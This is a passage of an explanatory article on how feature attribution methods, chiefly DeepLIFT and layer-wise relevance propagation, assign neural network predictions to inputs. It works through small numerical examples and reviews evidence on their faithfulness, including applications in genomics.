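# DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and random masking: how they attribute neural network predictions to inputs, and how far to trust them

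## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its inputs?

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of a machine learning model. It gives each part of the input, such as a pixel of a photograph, a word of a film review or a letter of a DNA sequence, a score for its share in the output. The list of scores is called an attribution. For images, people usually draw it as a saliency map, with the high-scoring pixels lit up. Engineers use attributions to look for faults in a model. Lenders are interested in them too, because US law requires a creditor who turns down a loan application to state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to pick those reasons by attribution.

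*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a network's output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also works backwards but passes down differences between the actual input and a reference input. The method in *RISE* (2018) hides random parts of an image many times and records how the output changes, without looking inside the network.

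### Networks, logits and gradients

A standard feed-forward network alternates two operations. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers coming from the layer before, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole thing as

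f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

where Wˡ holds the weights of layer l, bˡ its biases, and φ is the nonlinear function. Convolutional layers fit the same formula once one rearranges the image into columns. In a classifier the last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and a further step converts the logits to probabilities. An attribution usually explains the logit or the probability of a single class, so the thing to divide up is one number.

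The gradient lists the rate at which the network's output changes when each input feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes all of these rates together in a backward pass, which works from the output towards the input. The pass multiplies by each weight it crosses and by the slope of each ReLU (1 if the unit is on, 0 if off), and adds up the products over all the paths that lead to a given feature. This is the chain rule from calculus, and frameworks for training networks already implement it, so the gradient is very easy to compute.

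### When the answer is obvious

Attributing a linear model's prediction to its inputs is straightforward, because each input contributes its weight times its value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy model of someone's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. If the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the capital comes to $115,000, of which $105,000 is due to the first investment and $10,000 to the second.

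The gradient here is (1.05, 10), which ranks the two investments in the opposite order. That order is correct for deciding where to put the next dollar, but not for explaining where the existing money came from. Multiplying each gradient entry by its feature's value, a method known as gradient × input, recovers the contributions.

However, $105,000 is the first investment's contribution only when compared with investing nothing in it. If the person would have invested $90,000 in it anyway, only the last $10,000 counts, and the contribution is $10,500. In general, an input's contribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and some baseline value.

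Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, DeepLIFT, a basic form of LRP and one-at-a-time removal all give the same scores when the model is linear and the baseline is zero. They also prove that none of these methods can give scores that match the effect of removing every possible set of features if the model is nonlinear, because a single number per feature cannot represent how features combine.

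### Where it stops being obvious

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a network so small that one can check everything by hand. It has two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and one ReLU unit, h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). The output is y = 1 − h, which works out as

y = min(1, i₁ + i₂).

The network behaves like an alarm that either of two smoke detectors can set off. Its output is 1 at the input i₁ = i₂ = 1 and 0 at a baseline of zeros, so there is one unit of output to account for.

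The gradient is 0 for both inputs. Their sum is 2, well past the point where the output levels off, so a small change in i₁ or i₂ doesn't change the output. Gradient × input is therefore 0 for both as well.

Removing one feature at a time works no better. Setting i₁ to 0 leaves y at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the leave-one-out score of i₁, the change in output when only i₁ is removed, is 0. The score of i₂ is 0 for the same reason. Yet setting both to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Each input looks irrelevant because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. This is usually called saturation, and it is likely wherever a model has redundant evidence, such as two patches of a photograph that would each be enough to identify the animal.

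A third approach comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to split a joint payoff among players. We start from the baseline, add the features one by one, and note how much the output rises at each step. The Shapley value of a feature is its average gain over all possible orders. In our example, whichever of i₁ and i₂ comes first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input therefore gets a score of 1/2, and the two scores add up to the total change in y.

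With d features the formula, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) give it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is

φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of features already added and v(S) is the output with the features in S at their actual values. In the simplest version, everything else sits at the baseline. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. For i₁ there are two sets to consider. The empty set has weight 1/2 and a gain of 1, the set {i₂} has weight 1/2 and a gain of 0, and the total is 1/2.

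However, an exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, so practical methods approximate the scores. The subsets also include mixtures of input and baseline, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspect that some of these are so unlike the training data that they distort the scores.

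In this example, 1/2 each is hard to dispute, because the inputs play identical roles and so should get equal scores, and the scores should add up to 1. But symmetry won't settle most cases, and Wang and colleagues point out that the general problem has d unknowns and only one prediction to determine them. Sundararajan and colleagues show that reasonable methods can disagree even on a function as simple as min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Shapley values again give each input 1/2. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from baseline to input, gives the whole unit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along that line. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

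### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much access to the model they require, and that is a practical way to sort them.

Some attribution methods need only the plain gradient, computed once or several times. These include gradient × input, integrated gradients, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late convolutional layer to draw a coarse map.

DeepLIFT and LRP also run a backward pass through the network, but with different rules for handling the units. People sometimes call them gradient-free, which is true only in that they replace the gradient with something else. They still need the weights and the activity of every hidden unit. Ancona and colleagues show that ordinary gradient code will compute DeepLIFT's basic rule, or the LRP rule called ε-LRP, if you replace the slope at each nonlinear unit with a ratio. For ε-LRP, the ratio is the unit's output divided by its input.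 With a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the slope. So on a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input and gives the same two zeros in the smoke-detector example. Other LRP rules do not reduce to gradient × input. Papers therefore classify LRP differently, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among gradient-based methods without further comment.

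The remaining methods only require submitting inputs to a model and reading its outputs, so they work on models behind a commercial API and on models that aren't neural networks.

- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the output.
- RISE covers many random parts at once and averages the results.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on masked versions of the input.
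- KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), does the same with weights chosen so that the fitted coefficients estimate Shapley values.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 methods that work by removing features. They describe each one by how it removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises the results as a score. These methods need little access to the model, but they are slow because every altered input requires a fresh run. Ancona and colleagues mention that a single image can take hours, and they find that the size of the occluding patch strongly affects the resulting attribution map.

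### Terms for judging an attribution

The *baseline*, or reference, is the input that stands for "nothing there". Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use an all-zero image, which matches the background. DNA has no blank letter, so they use either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. The choice matters because replacing a black pixel with a black baseline changes nothing. The pixel's leave-one-out score and Shapley value are then both 0, even if its blackness drives the prediction.

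*Completeness* means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. DeepLIFT's name for it is summation-to-delta. LRP has a similar property called conservation, which means that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In the smoke-detector example, the Shapley values are complete, but the gradient and leave-one-out scores are not. Completeness alone is a weak guarantee, since scores of 5 and −4 would also add up to 1.

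An attribution method has *implementation invariance* if it gives the same attribution for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal structures differ. The gradient has this property, and so do exact Shapley values, which depend only on outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks with identical outputs on which DeepLIFT and LRP give different scores. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless list DeepLIFT's basic rule and the standard LRP rules as invariant. The two networks show that this is wrong for DeepLIFT. Whether LRP is invariant depends on the rule used, because any rule equivalent to gradient × input is invariant, like the gradient itself.

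*Faithfulness* is agreement between an attribution and what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, refer to the model's true reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour on a particular input. Both descriptions mean little without a stated test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The smoke detectors help show how this happens. One of the measures, sufficiency, keeps only the chosen feature and checks that the output is preserved. The explanation "i₁ is what matters" gets the best possible mark because the output is preserved when only i₁ is kept. Another measure, comprehensiveness, deletes the chosen feature and counts a large drop in the output as success. Deleting i₁ causes no drop, so the same explanation gets the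 worst possible mark.

*Plausibility* is how sensible an attribution looks to a person. People can easily mistake it for faithfulness, because a saliency map that highlights the animal and ignores the background seems to show that the model works as intended. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow, even though an inaccurate map outlining the wolf would look more sensible.

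Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. They also argue that explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

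Ancona and colleagues give a real example, a network classifying a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gives high scores to the empty middle of the digit, which seems plausible because a zero has a hole in it. The map made by removing pixels one at a time is more scattered. Deleting pixels in the order each map ranked them revealed a difference that nobody could have seen by looking at the maps: the scattered map's ranking changed the output faster at first, and the integrated gradients ranking overtook it only after about 20 pixels.

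Training a model to produce more plausible explanations doesn't ensure that they match its behavior either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies models trained with extra objectives that shape their explanations, on data with a planted shortcut. Models with better-looking explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have better-looking explanations.

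## How does DeepLIFT pass differences from a reference back through a network?

The gradient gave both smoke detectors a score of 0 because it measures only the effect of a tiny change. DeepLIFT instead uses the whole difference between the input and a reference input. It runs the network on both and records how much each unit's activity differs between the two runs. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed it.

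### Differences, contributions and multipliers

Let t be a unit's activity on the actual input and t⁰ its activity on the reference. The *difference-from-reference* is Δt = t − t⁰. The user chooses only the reference input, since running the network on it settles t⁰ for every other unit. Shrikumar and colleagues then give each xᵢ that feeds into t a *contribution score* C(Δxᵢ, Δt), and they require summation-to-delta:

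Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

Dividing a contribution by the difference it came from gives a *multiplier*:

m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

A multiplier is like a slope, except that it covers a finite step. Multipliers also combine the way slopes do. If inputs xᵢ feed hidden units yⱼ, and those feed z, then

m(Δxᵢ, Δz) = Σⱼ m(Δxᵢ, Δyⱼ) × m(Δyⱼ, Δz)

With this *chain rule for multipliers*, the inputs' contributions still add up to Δz. If we multiply both sides by Δxᵢ and sum over all the inputs, the contributions to each hidden unit add up to Δyⱼ, and the hidden units' contributions add up to Δz. So DeepLIFT only needs a rule for each type of unit, and can then compute every input's contribution in a single backward pass.

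### The Linear and Rescale rules

The *Linear rule* covers weighted sums, y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. The bias b cancels when we subtract the reference output, so each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is its weight, wᵢ.

The *Rescale rule* covers units with a single input, y = f(x), such as a ReLU. That input must account for all of Δy, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to 0, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT instead uses the ordinary gradient, which the ratio approaches.

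These two rules are enough for the smoke detectors. Let z be the weighted sum that enters the ReLU.

| | Reference | Actual input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either input to z is its weight, −1. From z to h it is −1/−2 = 0.5, and from h to y it is −1. The product is 0.5, and since each input differs from its reference by 1, each gets a score of 0.5. The gradient also multiplies factors along this path, but its middle factor is the slope of the ReLU at z = −1, which is 0, so the gradient for each input is 0.

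Rescale also avoids the jump in gradient × input scores at a threshold. For a unit y = max(0, x − 10) with a reference input of 0, the output at x = 9.9 is 0, and both gradient × input and DeepLIFT give x a score of 0. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but gradient × input gives x a score of 10.1 and implicitly assigns −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT's multiplier is 0.1/10.1, so x gets a score of 0.1, which grows smoothly as x increases.

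Both examples depend on the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, a reference of zeros makes every unit's reference activity 0. The Rescale ratio then equals the ε-LRP ratio, so DeepLIFT, like ε-LRP, gives the same scores as gradient × input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) states this equivalence for zero references without mentioning biases. The smoke detectors are a counterexample, because the bias of 1 switches the ReLU on at the reference.

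Max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest of several values, is harder to handle because the unit with the largest value on the actual input is often not the one with the largest value on the reference. This makes it unclear which two values to compare. Shrikumar and colleagues left the best treatment as an open question. Koenen and Wright let users treat the layer as an average during the backward pass.

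### RevealCancel, for inputs that cancel out

Rescale gives a single multiplier to everything that enters a unit. This can hide an input whose effect another input cancels. Shrikumar and colleagues use the minimum of two numbers as their example, built as

o = i₁ − h, where h = max(0, i₁ − i₂)

With i₁ = 3, i₂ = 2 and a reference of zeros, the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, so its multiplier is 1. Input i₁ reaches the output by two routes, directly with multiplier 1 and through h with multiplier −1. These cancel, so i₁ gets 0. Input i₂ has multiplier (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1 and gets the whole output of 2.

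Shrikumar and colleagues call this result misleading, because i₂ can only lower h if i₁ has raised it first. The *RevealCancel rule* therefore splits Δx, the difference entering a unit, into the sum of its positive terms, Δx⁺, and the sum of its negative terms, Δx⁻. It then measures the effect of each part twice, once with the other part absent and once with it present, and takes the average:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

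Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The positive and negative parts get separate multipliers, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In effect, the rule computes exact Shapley values for a game whose two players are the positive terms and the negative terms.

For the minimum, the positive part is 3 (from i₁) and the negative part is −2 (from i₂). Adding the 3 first raises h from 0 to 3, and adding it after the −2 raises h from 0 to 1, so the positive part contributes ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Adding the −2 first leaves h at 0, and adding it after the 3 lowers h from 3 to 1, so the negative part contributes ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2) = −1. Since o = i₁ − h, input i₁ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and input i₂ gets 0 − (−1) = 1. The exact Shapley values are also 1 and 1. Integrated gradients gives the same answer as Rescale here, though, and its developers thought either answer was defensible.

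RevealCancel isn't always better than Rescale. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its input reaches 10, and on some image it receives contributions of +12 and −6 relative to a reference of 0. The total is 6, so the unit still outputs zero and Rescale passes nothing back. The +12 alone would have activated the unit, so RevealCancel gives the positive part +1 and the negative part −1. If inputs below the threshold are just noise, RevealCancel has passed that noise on to the pixels.

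### Which output to explain, and against which reference

DeepLIFT usually explains the logit rather than the probability, because a probability can't rise above 1. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the DeepLIFT paper, gives an example in which the logit is x₁ + x₂ and a sigmoid function turns it into a probability. At the reference of zeros, the probability is 0.5. With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, it is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets the whole difference of 0.5. If x₂ also rises to 100, the probability hardly changes, but the two inputs split the 0.5, so the score of x₁ drops to 0.25. When DeepLIFT explains the logit instead, x₁ gets a score of 100 in both cases.

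When there are several classes, a pixel that raises every logit by 3 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a pixel's average contribution over all the classes from its contribution to each logit, so that such a pixel gets 0.

An all-zero reference suits handwritten digits, but it can mislead on DNA. Networks usually take each DNA position as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. If a unit gives weight 5 to A and weight 4 to C, G and T, an A contributes 5 relative to a reference of zeros. Subtracting the average weight, 4.25, from all four weights and adding it to the bias doesn't change the network's output for any DNA sequence, because each position contains exactly one letter. But it reduces the A's contribution to 0.75. The 2016 paper dealt with this by centring the weights before scoring. Using average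 letter frequencies as the reference also helps. With frequencies of 0.25 each, the contributions of the four channels at that position sum to 0.75 whether or not the weights are centred.

Shuffled copies of the sequence have the advantage of being DNA themselves. A recent genetics study, *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, used 20 shuffled copies of each sequence. The shuffling kept the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs but broke up the longer patterns that proteins recognise.

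*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) points out that DeepLIFT always assigns 0 to a feature whose value equals its reference value, because the difference being multiplied is 0. This happens with any single reference. For example, a black baseline gives black pixels an attribution of 0.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against many references and averages the scores. It grew out of *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which called DeepLIFT's rules "intuitive, but arbitrary" and proposed replacing them with Shapley values computed for each component of a network. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* turned this proposal into the first version of DeepSHAP, which used a single reference, the average input.

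Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, showed that this was the wrong way round. One should compute a separate attribution for each reference and average the attributions:

φ(x) = (1/|D|) Σ φ(x, x′), summed over the references x′ in D

The order of averaging changes the scores in the smoke detector example. Suppose both detectors are on, and we use two references, one with both off and one with both on. Averaging the references first gives (0.5, 0.5), where the output is already 1, the same as for the actual input, so both inputs get 0. If we compute attributions for each reference first, each input gets 0.5 against the first and 0 against the second, which averages to 0.25. These two average scores sum to 0.5, which equals the actual output of 1 minus the average output of the two references, 0.5.

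Chen and colleagues prove that averaging the exact Shapley values for each reference gives the exact Shapley values for the whole set of references, provided that "removing" a feature means swapping in the reference value without adjusting the other features. But DeepLIFT's scores for each reference aren't always exact Shapley values. Rescale finds the exact value for a nonlinear unit and divides it among the unit's inputs in proportion to their size. If the smoke detectors read i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 3, DeepLIFT gives them 0.25 and 0.75 under either rule. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because either detector alone would set off the alarm.

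These errors can build up over layers. Jung and Oh (2021) report in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* that DeepLIFT tends to drift away from the true Shapley values as it passes through many nonlinear layers. They avoid most of the problem by stopping at the last convolutional layer and scoring its feature maps instead of pixels. These scores are exact if the layers between the feature maps and the output are linear. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), DASP gets closer to Shapley values than DeepLIFT, but it needs at least one model evaluation per input feature, while DeepLIFT needs a fixed number regardless of how many features there are.

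Averaging also reduces the blind spot. Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and compared using an all-black reference with using 1,000 random training images as references. With the black reference, dark regions got very little credit, even where they were plainly part of the object. Using the random images corrected this.

The set of references also determines what the scores mean. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the same three researchers explain a network's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. When he is compared with the general population, his age and sex dominate the explanation. When he is compared with other older men, his sex no longer contributes, his age matters less, and his physical activity becomes much more important. Neither explanation is wrong, but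 the second would probably be more useful to a doctor.

### The two experiments of 2017

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of test images correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. They scored every pixel for both digits, subtracted the target digit's score from the original digit's, and erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), choosing those with the largest positive differences. They then measured how far this moved the network's log-odds towards the target digit, using 1,000 test images of the original digit.

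DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than any other backward-pass method. Using Rescale on some layers made the results worse, so much of the gain seems to come from how RevealCancel treats inputs that cancel each other. Integrated gradients, which also avoids saturation, did about as well as gradient × input. The researchers concluded that saturation and threshold jumps, the problems that motivated DeepLIFT, are not common on MNIST.

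The second experiment used artificial DNA, so the researchers knew which letters mattered. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns, or motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither. They trained one network on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1's, and whether it contained TAL1's.

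For each sequence, they took the five stretches that best matched each motif and compared each stretch's match strength with its total score. A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores on the TAL1 task and low scores on the GATA1 task. On the "both" task, it should give both motifs high scores, and higher still when they occur together.

- Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, gave TAL1 motifs positive scores on the GATA1 task and showed no sign that the two motifs work together.
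- Gradient × input gave scores that jumped suddenly once a match reached a certain strength, as in the threshold example, so some weak chance matches got far too much credit.
- Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif a score of zero or less on the "both" task. RevealCancel never did.

The minimum example would lead us to expect the last result, since "both present" is a kind of minimum. The cleanest maps came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is because the convolutional units act as motif detectors, and the input to a detector that hasn't fired is mostly noise. That explanation is sensible, but the best combination differed between the two datasets, and real data has no planted motifs to help us choose.

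### DeepLIFT in genomics

DeepLIFT has probably been used most in genomics. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) measured which stretches of DNA are open to proteins in 817,740 human fetal cells. They trained convolutional networks called ChromBPNet to predict this from the DNA sequence, and kept the models for 189 cell types. They used DeepLIFT to score every letter, and a program called TF-MoDISco to group the high-scoring stretches into 508 motifs. More than half of the motifs combined two binding sites, and 15 had negative scores, which suggests that they keep DNA closed.

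Liu and colleagues examined an enhancer (a stretch of DNA that boosts a gene's activity) near the genes for part of the haemoglobin molecule. Staining of mouse embryos showed that the enhancer was active in the liver cells that become red blood cells, and DeepLIFT highlighted two GATA motifs in it. GATA1 is essential for making red blood cells, so the result is very plausible. However, the staining tested only the enhancer as a whole. Showing that the two motifs drive it would require changing their DNA letters.

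Researchers also use the scores to decide which letters to change. *Sensitive, direct detection of non-coding off-target base editor unwinding and editing* used ChromBPNet contribution scores to identify four motifs covering 27 of 150 letters in a region active in T cells, whereas a standard motif database listed at least 13 motifs covering 110 letters. The study then focused on one letter in one of the four motifs as a target for gene editing. In *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, DeepLIFT scores helped locate pairs of motifs for measurements of enhancer activity.

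Such experiments are rare. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods of all kinds in genomics. Only 2.81% checked their interpretations in the laboratory, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and 86% used a single method. Most reported one to three successful examples and did not mention failures.

Zhou and colleagues also ran their own test of DeepLIFT and four other methods on three large pretrained DNA models. For each of five transcription factors, they checked whether the highest-scoring stretch of DNA overlapped the known binding site. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method. For GATA1 and MAX, it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero for every method.

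It is hard to tell whether the methods or the models caused that last result. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could predict binding quite well from the overall mix of letters and ignore the motif. A faithful attribution would then miss the motif too. Zhou and colleagues also blanked out letters in each method's order of importance, and the predictions for SP1 and TBP hardly fell with any method. They take this as evidence that the attributions are unfaithful, but it would also happen if these models keep predicting binding when most of the sequence is blank.

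In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the most similar lists of top-20 positions, sharing roughly 13 of the 20. The paper describes their score of 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but the score divides the shared positions by all the positions on either list. Across whole sequences, the average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods.

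Some faults come from the data rather than the attribution method. Laboratories use enzymes that cut DNA to measure how open it is, and these enzymes cut some letter patterns more readily than others. A network trained on the raw measurements learns this bias along with the biology, and a faithful attribution will highlight both. The *ChromBPNet* paper deals with this by modelling the enzyme's bias separately.

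*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other problems. A network can predict well and still respond erratically to small changes in the sequence, which makes gradient-based scores unstable. Gradients also describe changes that aren't possible in real DNA, such as a little more A without less of anything else. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) presents a correction for this. Two further problems apply directly to DeepLIFT. Many genomic models predict a profile along the DNA. The user has to reduce this profile to a single number before scoring, and the choice of number can change the attribution considerably. Also, one score per letter can't show that two motifs work only together, or only at a certain distance from each other.

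DeepLIFT also did worse than the plain gradient in a recent benchmark. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. They added 400 artificial variants with known links to height and checked which methods ranked them near the top. The plain gradient had the best overall balance of recall, precision and stability, ahead of DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. The choice of reference may partly explain DeepLIFT's result. Reynolds and Pan used the most common version of each variant as the reference, so anyone who carries the common version gets a DeepLIFT score of 0 for it. They then averaged the size of the scores over everyone, so a rare variant would rank low even if the network responded strongly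 to it.

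## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide up a prediction?

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each unit divides its share of the output, called its *relevance*, among the units that feed it. The user has to choose the rule for this division, and that choice can change the sign of a score. DeepLIFT's scores depend on which reference input the user picks, but LRP needs no reference because it runs the network only on the actual input.

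### Conservation

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by the conservation constraint and left the formula open. Each unit must pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = …

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer and Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i in the layer below. At the input layer, the pixels' relevance scores add up to the network's output.

Many useless attributions also meet this condition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, mention two: spreading the output evenly over all the pixels, and giving everything to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues give a less obvious example, which divides a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The scores add up correctly, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, even for features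 that pushed the output in the opposite direction.

### The z-rule on a small network

The most basic rule in use is the *z-rule*, also called LRP-0. Let aᵢ be the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ the weight from i to j, and bⱼ the bias of j. Unit i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, whose weighted sum is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

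Take a network with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden units and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1

y = h₁ − h₂ = 2

The output has a relevance of 2. Hidden unit h₁ contributes 3 to the output and h₂ contributes −1, so these are also the two units' relevances. Each hidden unit then divides its relevance between the inputs.

| | Relevance | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ |
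|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 3 |

In the second row, the inputs contribute 2 and −1 to h₂, whose activity is 1, so their shares are 2 and −1. Multiplying these shares by h₂'s relevance of −1 gives −2 and 1. Input x₂ gets a positive score here because it reduces the activity of a unit that lowers the output.

With both units active, the network computes y = −x₁ + 1.5x₂, so gradient × input also gives −1 and 3. The two methods always agree on ReLU networks because an active ReLU outputs its weighted sum zⱼ, which cancels the denominator.

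When both smoke detectors are on, the hidden unit is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output unit's bias. The z-rule therefore assigns all the relevance to that bias and gives both detectors 0, which is also what the gradient gives them.

Bach and colleagues allow users to redistribute the bias's relevance among the unit's inputs. If we split it evenly at both layers, each detector gets 0.5, which matches the Shapley values. But an even split gives relevance to inputs that have no effect. If we add a third input whose weight is 0, it gets −1/3 and the two detectors get 2/3 each.

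### Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

When a unit's contributions nearly cancel, the z-rule divides by a number close to zero. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 1 has contributions of 10 and −9.9, it passes down 100 and −99. The *ε-rule* adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the same unit passes down 50 and −49.5, which add up to only 0.5 because the constant absorbs the rest. It absorbs relevance mainly at units with weak or contradictory evidence, which makes the map sparser.

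The *αβ-rule* divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

where zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of the positive and the negative contributions. The 2015 paper writes the rule with a plus sign and requires α + β = 1. One of its examples, α = β = ½, would give positive relevance to inputs that lowered the activity of a relevant unit. Later papers avoid this by subtracting the second term and not letting β be negative.

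Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the *z⁺-rule*, which ignores negative contributions. The *γ-rule* adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight before applying the z-rule. It equals the z-rule when γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows.

The small network shows how much the rule matters.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
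| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | −1.33 | 7.33 | 6 |
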